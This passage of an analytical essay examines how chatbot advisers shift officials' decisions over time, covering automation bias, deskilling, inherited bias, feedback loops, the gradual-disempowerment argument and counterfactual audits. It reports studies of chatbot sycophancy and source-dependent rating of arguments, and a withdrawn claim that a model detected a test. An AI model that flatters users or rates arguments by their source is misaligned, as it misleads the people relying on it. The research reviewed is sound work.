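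Advice from a chatbot can do similar damage even when doctors are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual sources. For 22 of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three patients. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

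Physicians who received recommendations without errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received faulty recommendations for three patients scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from those three patients, it averaged about 28 points on each.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between good advice and partly bad advice. Some of that gap may be the benefit of good advice. If physicians would have scored 75% without AI, for example, the errors did little harm and the correct recommendations helped the other group a lot. Either way, the content of the advice changed the diagnoses of doctors who had been trained to question it.

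### How far a person moves towards the advice

Experiments on automation bias need a correct answer, because otherwise nobody can tell which advice is wrong. Borderline benefits claims often don't have one. Psychologists have another method that doesn't need it, the judge–adviser experiment. The "judge" is whoever makes the decision. She gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. Her weight of advice is how far she moved, as a fraction of the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

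$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}.$$

Suppose a benefits officer rates how severely a claimant's condition limits his ability to work, on a scale from 0 to 100. Her first rating is 40, the adviser's is 60, and her final rating is 50. The weight she gave the advice is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.5, because she moved halfway to the adviser's rating. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it. The measure becomes unreliable when her first rating is close to the adviser's. If her first rating were 40 and the adviser's 41, a final rating of 43 would give a weight of 3, and if both were 40, the formula would divide by zero.

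The weight also helps explain how a small tilt in the advice changes decisions. Tilt here means a systematic lean relative to the officers' first ratings. Suppose the office approves every claim with a final rating of at least 50, the adviser rates every claim 2 points higher than the officer first does, and the weight is always 0.5. Every final rating then rises by 1 point, but the decision changes only for claims the officers first rated between 49 and 50. If 1% of all claims are in that range, the approval rate rises by 1 percentage point.

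On the same assumptions, the office's six-point rise over five years would require final ratings to be 6 points higher. A 12-point tilt in the advice would produce that increase if officers gave the advice a weight of 0.5, and so would a 6-point tilt if they adopted it completely. The approval rate would be the same in both cases, so no one can tell from it whether the advice has become more lenient or the officers more compliant.

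### Whether people prefer algorithms

Researchers debated for some years whether people give algorithms too little weight or too much. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) cites the two best-known papers. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoided algorithmic advice even when it was better than human predictions, a tendency that became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in tasks with objective answers.

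Later work suggests that neither is a general rule. Venerina and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 165 people. Some heard a synthetic voice, presented as an AI system, give answers that went against common moral views. The answers alone had relatively little effect, but when the voice added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning, it swayed people about as much as six actors who had all been told to give the same answer.

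People's opinions of an adviser are also a poor guide to its influence, so an office that measures trust in its adviser could misjudge the adviser's effect on decisions. In one experiment in Romeo and Conti's review, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but relied on it anyway. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or receive no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

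### Advisers that flatter

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise their ideas, which researchers call sycophancy. In principle, a sycophantic adviser could strengthen an institution's existing lean without having one of its own. If most officers were inclined to be generous, the chatbot would give them extra arguments for generosity, and the office would become more generous. An auditor who asked the chatbot neutral questions might find nothing wrong with it.

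Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Each of 1,510 American adults did ten of 30 decision tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or rating a government policy. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first spent two and a half to four minutes with one of two chatbots. One chatbot had instructions that imitated ordinary consumer products. The other had extra instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Participants began the chat with a prepared message, which they could edit, that told the chatbot their leaning.

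Both chatbots were sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering one.

Conlon and Schwardmann then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. With no chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. (The standard deviation measures how widely choices are spread, so it can be used to compare different tasks.) The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

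Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive the groups apart. Instead, the gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the narrowing was at least marginally significant in only ten of these. Only one task, on how much people would pay for coffee, had comparable evidence of a widening gap.

The most likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot provides some useful information. Participants became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and the groups moved closer together when the chatbot mentioned more facts or more opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a certain amount of flattery and discount it, so that only unusual flattery affects them. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits this explanation. But the analysis of causes was exploratory, and frequent users may differ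 from others in many ways.

Chatbots on the market also seem unlikely to be much more flattering than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All favoured the user's leaning, but models had not become more sycophantic since 2024. Participants rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so companies may have little reason to go further.

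These results count against the simple story when applied to an office. Suppose 80% of officers lean towards generous decisions and 20% towards strict ones. In the experiment, people who leaned towards higher choices moved down by 0.113 standard deviations after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and people who leaned towards lower ones moved up by 0.103. If officers responded in the same way, the office's average would change by 0.8 × (−0.113) + 0.2 × 0.103, or about −0.07 standard deviations, making the office slightly less generous. The more flattering chatbot would barely change the average.

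Replacing an ordinary chatbot with a flattering one could still strengthen a lean, because the office would lose the moderating effect and become more generous again. Conlon and Schwardmann also acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identities, such as politics and conflicts between groups. Immigration or policing decisions might fall into that category. For everyday administrative decisions, the best evidence so far is that an ordinary chatbot makes officers' decisions more alike. That would still be influence, and if the chatbot supplied one-sided information, it could move the whole office.

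### Whether people notice

The experiments give several reasons to distrust what staff say about an adviser's influence, though asking them would be the easiest way for an institution to look for it.

In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products on Amazon after reading customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. They consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes affected their judgements more. The summary had more influence when people read it first, whereas the reviews had a similar influence in either position. An officer who reads a summary before opening the file is therefore following the order that gave the summary more influence in this experiment.

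Advice can also change decisions without changing what people think of the adviser. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similarly attractive shares, discuss them with a chatbot that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. For half the participants, the chatbot adapted its arguments to their circumstances and values but kept the same recommendation and evidence. Adapting the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, but made no detectable difference to any of seven ratings of the chatbot, including its correctness and trustworthiness. People who started further from the chatbot's ranking moved further towards it, but judged its advice less correct.

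However, participants who received the personalised arguments reported feeling more influenced. In a survey, "Did this change your mind?" may therefore be a better question than "Is this tool any good?" The participants could judge this more easily than office staff, though, because they had written down their own ranking a few minutes earlier. An officer who reads the recommendation together with the file has no first decision to compare it with.

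A decision-maker may also come to regard the adviser's reasoning as her own. Venerina and colleagues had participants answer both aloud and privately in writing. People who had faced a unanimous group gave a different answer in writing in 56% of cases, so they often knew they were only going along with the group. Among people who had heard the AI's reasons, the figure was 2.6%, which suggests that those who followed the AI were persuaded. In interviews afterwards, some of them described the decision as entirely their own. The interviews were only illustrative, but Venerina and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated its effect on them.

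Advice can remove doubts that an officer might otherwise have reported. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. Officers in a benefits office might similarly decide claims that they would once have sent back for more evidence. They would have no reason to mention this in a survey, because the claims would no longer seem uncertain to them.

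The change in the benefits office is also too small for staff to notice. Suppose the office has 20 officers, who each decide 50 claims a month. By the end of the fifth year, the adviser adds 60 approvals a month, or three per officer. To report this accurately, an officer would have to know that she would have refused three particular claims out of 50 under a standard she last used five years ago. Surveys may turn up useful complaints, such as summaries that leave out medical evidence. But if staff report no influence, that is very weak evidence that the adviser has none.

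### From one session to several years

If the effect of advice stays the same size, it causes a single jump in the approval rate and no drift. The rate drifts only if the adviser's tilt, the weight officers give its advice or the share of borderline claims changes. So evidence that advice can change a person's decisions within an hour doesn't show that it will change an institution's decisions a great deal over five years.

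Single-session experiments provide little evidence about such changes. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend in the chatbot's effect over ten tasks, but the median participant finished the experiment in an hour. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with reliable systems. It could also shrink after a public failure, as their third experiment suggests. Only studies that follow people for months or years can show which outcome is more common.

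Even repeated measurements of the weight of advice could miss an adviser's growing influence. Suppose a new officer gives a claim a first rating of 40, sees advice of 60, and settles on 50. Five years later, having absorbed some of the adviser's leniency, she gives an identical claim a first rating of 50, sees the same advice, and settles on 55. Her weight of advice is 0.5 both times, but her final rating has gone from 10 to 15 points above her original unaided rating of 40.

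The experiments also tested frequent, outright errors, whereas drift would come from a slight lean in borderline claims. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into the recommendations for three of six patients. An office would probably stop trusting an adviser that failed so often. A slight lean gives officers much less reason for suspicion, so they might follow it more readily, but each recommendation would also have less effect. The large losses in the medical experiments therefore can't be used to forecast what would happen in the benefits office.

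Institutions also have supervisors, appeals and second opinions, which most of these experiments leave out. If a second officer reviewed every claim independently and reversed half of the decisions that the adviser had changed, the six-point rise would shrink to three. She would reverse far fewer if she first read the same AI summary. So how much of the adviser's influence on individual officers shows up in the institution's figures depends partly on whether reviewers use the same adviser.

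## How small influences can build up or fade over years

An adviser's influence could keep growing for years in at least five ways, through changes in the staff, the adviser or the records they both rely on. Researchers have studied some of these far more than others.

| Possible route | Evidence from working institutions, over months or years | Evidence from laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Staff trust the adviser more as they use it | Indirect signs only | Short experiments |
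| Staff lose the skill to decide without it | Hospital studies lasting from six months to more than three years, with mixed results | Short experiments |
| Staff absorb the adviser's bias | None known | Several short experiments |
| Staff mistake one model's answer for a consensus | None known | None known |
| Past advised decisions become precedents or training data | None known that isolates the effect | One experiment, covering a single turn of the loop |

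### Trust that grows with use

An officer who has followed good advice many times has less reason to check the next recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which people's trust changed with an algorithm's performance, and others in which early mistakes made people rely on it less later. Flattery may also build trust. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering chatbots increased users' trust and dependence. But nobody seems to have tracked trust in an AI adviser through several years of office work. Dissent among US immigration officers fell while their risk tool stayed the same. This fits growing trust, but a change in the officers' politics would also explain it.

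Wang and Baiocchi use a small model to show how a habit of agreeing could develop. Let $Z_t$ be 1 if an officer sees advice in period $t$ and 0 if she doesn't. Her exposure, $S_t$, starts at 0 and then follows the rule

$$S_t = rS_{t-1} + (1-r)Z_{t-1}.$$

The number $r$ determines how long old experience continues to matter. If $r = 0.9$ and each period is a month, her exposure is nine-tenths of last month's exposure, plus one-tenth if she saw advice last month. When she sees a recommendation, her chance of agreeing with it is

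$$q + b + cS_t,$$

where $q$ is the chance that she would have agreed anyway, $b$ is the immediate effect of seeing the advice, and $c$ is the extra effect of full exposure. Suppose these are 0.70, 0.05 and 0.15, and she sees advice every month.

| Month | Exposure $S_t$ | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 = 0.100 | 76.5% |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.100 + 0.1 = 0.190 | 77.9% |
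| 4 | 0.9 × 0.190 + 0.1 = 0.271 | 79.1% |
| 13 | 0.718 | 85.8% |
| 25 | 0.920 | 88.8% |
| 61 | 0.998 | 90.0% |

Her chance of agreeing rises by almost 11 percentage points in the first year, by 3 in the second, and by just over 1 in the next three years combined. It levels off because each month closes only a tenth of the remaining gap between her exposure and its maximum of 1.

How quickly this happens depends on the length of a period, which in Wang and Baiocchi's version is a single decision. An officer who decides 50 claims a month would then reach 99.5% of full exposure within a month, so habituation would be over before anyone looked for drift. If $r$ were about 0.9994, she would be only halfway there after two years. Wang and Baiocchi didn't fit the model to data, and nobody appears to have estimated $r$ for officials.

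The model also casts some doubt on the example of the imaginary benefits office, where the adviser adds 0.1 points to the approval rate every month for five years. With $r = 0.9$ and monthly periods, habituation alone couldn't produce such a steady rise. Either officers' habits would have to form extremely slowly, or something else would have to be changing, such as the adviser's tilt or the share of borderline claims.

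More agreement can also mean that officers are learning. In another version of the model, exposure makes officers more likely to agree with correct recommendations and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time, and full exposure raises agreement with correct recommendations by 15 points and lowers agreement with wrong ones by the same amount. Overall agreement would then rise by 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15, or 9 points, because officers had become better at judging the advice. To distinguish this from growing deference, the office would have to measure agreement with wrong recommendations separately.

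### Losing the skill to decide alone

Loss of skill will probably increase the effect of any bias in the adviser's advice, though it doesn't itself push decisions in any particular direction. An officer who is out of practice at reading medical reports may be no more generous than before, but she will probably rely more on the adviser's reading of them.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth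 that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the AI caused this fall, it is a carry-over effect, and a large one for three months. But the study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The patients also differed somewhat between the periods. The second period had more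 men, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

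| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group's detection rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before, which counts against lasting harm but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the final phase.

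Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. AI may dull a doctor's unaided attention while she uses it regularly, with the effect disappearing after she stops. A benefits officer who sees advice on most claims is in the same position as the Polish doctors, so even a temporary effect could last as long as the office has the adviser.

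Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. But the doctors gained experience over those years, which could have hidden some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one clinical study, the Polish one.

Laboratory experiments have better control groups but cover much less time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked through problems with a chatbot that had the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning. Everyone did the last three problems alone. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so skipping a problem was a sign of giving up.

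| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap fell to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

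In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had similar scores beforehand, but they chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them might explain the result. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot and don't know whether the effect would have lasted an hour. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. If so, an officer might give up sooner on a confusing file. The effect on approvals would depend on what the office does with claims nobody has fully investigated.

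### Learning the adviser's bias

Officers might also keep their skills but gradually adopt the adviser's standard as their own. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this by showing participants groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asking whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the first 50 participants gave that answer 53% of the time.

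The researchers trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. This happened because the human answers were noisy. Suppose 53% of answers are "more sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones. A program can match the most answers by saying "more sad" every time, which will be right 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random answers with that slight lean, which led it to answer "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same lean, the program's lean stayed at three points.

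Borderline benefits claims resemble the noisy case. If officers approve 53% of them and no recorded fact explains which ones, an adviser trained to predict the officers' decisions could recommend approving them all.

In the next stage, new participants judged 300 groups of faces. They gave their own answer each time, saw the program's answer, and could then change theirs. When the program's answer differed from theirs, they switched 33% of the time. More importantly for drift, the share of "more sad" answers among their own first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no such rise, partly because those answers were less biased. Among participants who saw the program's answers but wrongly believed they came from another person, the share reached only 55.3%.

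A second task asked people to estimate what percentage of dots were moving to the right. One algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points. After five blocks with it, participants' own estimates were growing more biased by about a point per block. An accurate algorithm made people's estimates more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

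In Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had done a simulated medical task with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. A later test, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings reduced this inherited bias. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* showed that recommendations could strengthen or reverse people's gender stereotypes, depending on which way the advice leaned, so an adviser can change its users' decisions even if it doesn't share their bias. The result held up in a larger repeat of the experiment.

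These are the best demonstrations that people absorb a bias and carry it into judgements they make alone, but none shows how long the process would continue. A benefits officer who decides 50 claims a month would take six months to make 300 decisions. She would also have weekends off, colleagues, rules, and a written file to study rather than a picture shown for half a second.

### Many officials, one adviser

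If every officer consults the same model, its tilt will not average out. Suppose advisers' tilts vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average tilt of fifty independent advisers would typically be about 0.28 points from zero (2/√50), compared with 2 points for one shared adviser.

A shared adviser could also make officials too confident. Suppose a supervisor thinks a claim is equally likely to be valid or invalid, and asks three colleagues who are each right 80% of the time. If they reached their views independently and all say "valid", the odds that they are right are 64 to 1 (0.8³ to 0.2³). But if all three are repeating one chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the odds are only 4 to 1. A supervisor who doesn't know that they all relied on the chatbot might write its answer into the office's guidance, which would then reach officers who never use the chatbot.

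*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes how lower standards of evidence could spread through an organisation. One person checks AI answers less carefully and repeats them in conversation, and her colleagues, including those who don't use AI, start to accept weaker evidence. The paper presents this as a conjecture and offers no measurements. If it is right, an office that kept some officers away from the adviser for comparison might underestimate the adviser's influence, because those officers would have picked up part of it from their colleagues.

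### Past decisions as precedents and training data

Over five years, the imaginary adviser adds 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 approvals. An officer who looks up how her predecessors handled a borderline claim will find some of these approvals. If she follows them, the adviser is influencing her through the archive, and would continue to do so even if the office switched it off. This seems likely in an office that values consistency, but no one appears to have measured it.

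Suppliers can also use past decisions to train the next version of an adviser. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that bias then gets worse with each generation, because biased outputs lead to biased decisions, which become training data for the next model. It cites hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly.

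Whether the bias keeps getting worse depends on two numbers. The first is uptake, $u$, the share of a tilt in the advice that reaches the decisions. The second, $k$, is how strongly the retrained adviser reproduces last year's shift in decisions. If $k$ is 1, it copies the shift exactly, and if $k$ is 2, it doubles it. Suppose the adviser also has a built-in tilt of $c$ points, that it is retrained every year, and that officers' own standards stay the same. The shift in the approval rate in year $n$ is then

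$$d_n = u(c + k\,d_{n-1}).$$

With an uptake of 0.5 and a built-in tilt of 2 points, the shift develops like this:

| Reproduction $k$ | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | Levels off at 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | Levels off at 4 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.8 | Keeps growing until few borderline claims remain |

The shift levels off if $u \times k$ is less than 1, and otherwise continues to grow. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, the program turned a human lean of 3.1 points into one of 15.3, so $k$ was about 5. The next participants' own answers shifted by 6.4 points on average, so the uptake $u$ was about 0.4. The product is roughly 2, enough for growth. But the experiment stopped after one turn of the loop, and the task was so hard that the first participants were right only 63% of the time. When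 the program learned from accurate answers, $k$ was 1, so the product would be below 1 unless uptake was complete. Retraining should therefore be much less risky for an office whose decisions mostly follow clear rules than for one that decides many doubtful cases.

People can create a similar loop by hand, as policymakers did when they adjusted the US immigration detention tool in response to officers' objections.

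### What makes influence fade

Staff may get tired of an adviser and start to ignore it if it interrupts them too often. Doctors call this alert fatigue, and Wang and Baiocchi cite medical research on it going back to 2003. Pedersen and colleagues note that some doctors find the sound of a colonoscopy system disturbing and its false alarms exhausting.

Wang and Baiocchi's model also has a version in which exposure increases only when the adviser makes a mistake, and more exposure lowers agreement. If the adviser is wrong 20% of the time, exposure settles at around 0.2. If full exposure lowers agreement by 15 percentage points, agreement would fall from 75% to 72%. The model assumes that people learn of each mistake before their next decision, as a doctor might when an alarm turns out to be false, but a benefits officer may wait months for the result of an appeal.

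An official who decides claims with an AI adviser will hear about wrongful refusals more often than wrongful approvals, because claimants appeal against refusals but hardly anyone appeals against a wrongful approval. She could therefore learn to distrust the adviser when it recommends refusal but go on trusting it when it recommends approval. The approval rate would then rise even though she trusted the adviser less overall.

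Even obvious errors may not remove an adviser's influence. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Still, more than 40% of people took only Box B, compared with 15.3% in an experiment where chance determined the contents.

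In a version with five rounds, the supposed AI predicted in every round that some participants would take both boxes. When these participants took only Box B, they got nothing and saw that the prediction had been wrong. The share of people taking only Box B fell over the rounds, but in the last round it was still 30.6%, twice the rate in the earlier experiment with chance. The AI's predictions never changed, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adjusted their behaviour. Naito and Shirado studied predictions about the participants themselves rather than advice about a claimant, but a manager could similarly mistake growing agreement for proof that the adviser was improving.

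People can also return to their old habits without any particular failure, as bail judges in Kentucky did in the years after the state required them to consider a risk tool. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, exposure declines when advice stops. With $r = 0.9$ and monthly periods, 28% of it would remain after a year, so an officer who got the adviser back would need time to habituate again. The model assumes that earlier use has no effect on decisions made without advice, but Vicente and Matute found an effect, at least in the short term.

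### The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that small losses of human influence could accumulate across a whole society. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, summarise this as a gradual loss of control in which people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. The argument depends on roughly five premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

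1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. But laws, elections and moral convictions matter too. A benefits office pays many people whose work the state doesn't need. Kulveit's side could reply that these people vote and have relatives who work, so the state still depends on people like them.

2. AI will replace much of this human work and judgement, because organisations that refuse to use it will fall behind. Competition is weaker in some places than others, however. A benefits office has no rival, and a legislature can reserve its decisions for humans. That protection is worth less if the humans mostly follow an adviser.

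3. As institutions come to need people less, people will lose influence over them. Lee (2021) objects to talk of losing control on the grounds that we never had it. Chin and colleagues' definition suggests an answer. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and people can have more or less of that.

4. Losses in one area will make losses elsewhere harder to reverse. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence the law. But institutions also correct each other, as when the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The difficulty is that the scandal had victims who knew that something had gone wrong. A slow change in borderline decisions might have none.

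5. This loss of influence would be bad. Nyholm (2022) points out that control isn't always good, since control over other people can amount to slavery. This is a reasonable objection to wanting complete control over AI systems, particularly if their own interests turn out to matter. It has less force against wanting people to keep control over their food, homes and government.

Liu and colleagues present their experiments as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but acknowledge that there is little data on how such slow risks develop. Their results somewhat support the idea that people can become less willing to do a task themselves. They are very weak evidence for the third and fourth premises, which concern how institutions respond when they no longer need people. Measurable drift in a benefits office would be somewhat better evidence, but only if its staff and managers had also become less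 able to reverse it.

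## Testing the adviser's output with altered questions

An AI adviser's bias is easier to measure than its influence on officers, because an investigator can give the adviser the same claim a thousand times, which she can't do with an officer. In a counterfactual audit, she changes only one detail of a question, one that shouldn't affect the answer, and compares the answers. She might, for example, change the name on an old benefits claim from Miller to Yilmaz and see whether the adviser still recommends approval.

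Chatbots usually give somewhat different replies to the same question, so a single pair of answers shows very little. Suppose an adviser recommends approving a borderline claim 60% of the time, whatever the claimant's name. If the investigator asked once with each name, she would get opposite recommendations 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If she asked 1,000 times with each name, the standard error of the difference between the two approval rates would be about 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points would be very unlikely to be due to chance. She would also need to test many different claims, since the name might affect recommendations on back pain claims but not on cancer claims.

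### AlgorithmWatch's two examples

AlgorithmWatch altered requests of the kind officials might send to a chatbot. In one test, a policy analyst asked for replies to two emails about AI regulation. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a politician in Germany's centre-left SPD, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both asked what the evidence "most strongly supports". The reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation, and the reply to Merz's office favoured caution about it, each with "medium confidence". Both emails had also asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties, but this evidently didn't prevent the replies from differing.

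The reversal could come from the politicians' names, the opinions stated in the emails, or both, though AlgorithmWatch presents it as the effect of switching the politician. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Merz's office wrote that it worried about compliance costs. The analyst had also told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. A tester could separate the two possible causes by swapping the names and leaving the rest of each email unchanged.

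In the second test, the chatbot rated an argument for nuclear power from 0 (invalid) to 1 (compelling). It gave 0.78 when the argument was attributed to KOF, an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The chatbot explained the lower score by saying that the foundation was unlikely to hold this view. Many people would instead rate the argument higher if it came from the foundation, since an argument that convinces its natural opponents may be unusually good.

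AlgorithmWatch calls these tests small-scale and not systematic. Similar changes sometimes had no effect, and AlgorithmWatch had hardly any real prompts from officials.

Michele Loi, who co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch study, describes the underlying experiments in more detail. According to Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, both nuclear ratings come from a single conversation, in which Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same argument seven times in this order:

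| Source named | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| "Policy researchers" | 0.72 |
| A Green politician | 0.65 |
| Swiss Energy Foundation | 0.58 |
| A minister from the liberal FDP | 0.70 |
| Avenir Suisse, a think tank | 0.75 |
| KOF | 0.78 |

The foundation's name lowered the rating by 0.14 compared with no source, and KOF's raised it by 0.06. But the model could access its earlier ratings each time, so the order could have affected the results as well as the source. In eight of Loi's 26 conversations, all seven ratings were identical. In an earlier version of the paper, Loi stated that the model started afresh for each rating. He corrected this in October 2026 and withdrew his tables of effect sizes and his claim that some ratings stayed flat because the model had detected the test. The figures of 0.78 and 0.58 are best treated as an illustration.

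Loi's follow-up study is much stronger evidence. He registered the plan in advance, made a separate request for each rating, and collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chatbots and one automated evaluator. He also paired each source with two opposing arguments. These are the average ratings from GPT-6 Sol for two arguments about US AI policy:

| Argument | Source: CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Source: College Republicans |
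|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The effect of the source depended on the argument attributed to it. The gap between the sources was 0.28 for one argument and 0.02 in the opposite direction for the other. A preference for College Republicans alone would have raised their ratings by the same amount in both rows, and a difference in argument quality alone would have raised the better argument's ratings by the same amount in both columns. GPT-4o and the evaluator showed little of this pattern. Loi didn't collect ratings without a source, so we can't tell whether CODEPINK's name lowered the first argument's rating or the Republicans' name raised it.

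Whether a source should matter is also debatable. Loi argues that when readers can't check a claim themselves, who is making it is legitimate evidence. He objects that the models let doubts about who wrote an argument affect their score for its strength without explaining the connection. An auditor therefore has to decide beforehand which features should be irrelevant. A claimant's surname should clearly be irrelevant to a benefits claim, but an adviser can reasonably trust a specialist's report more than an anonymous note.

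### Combinations of features

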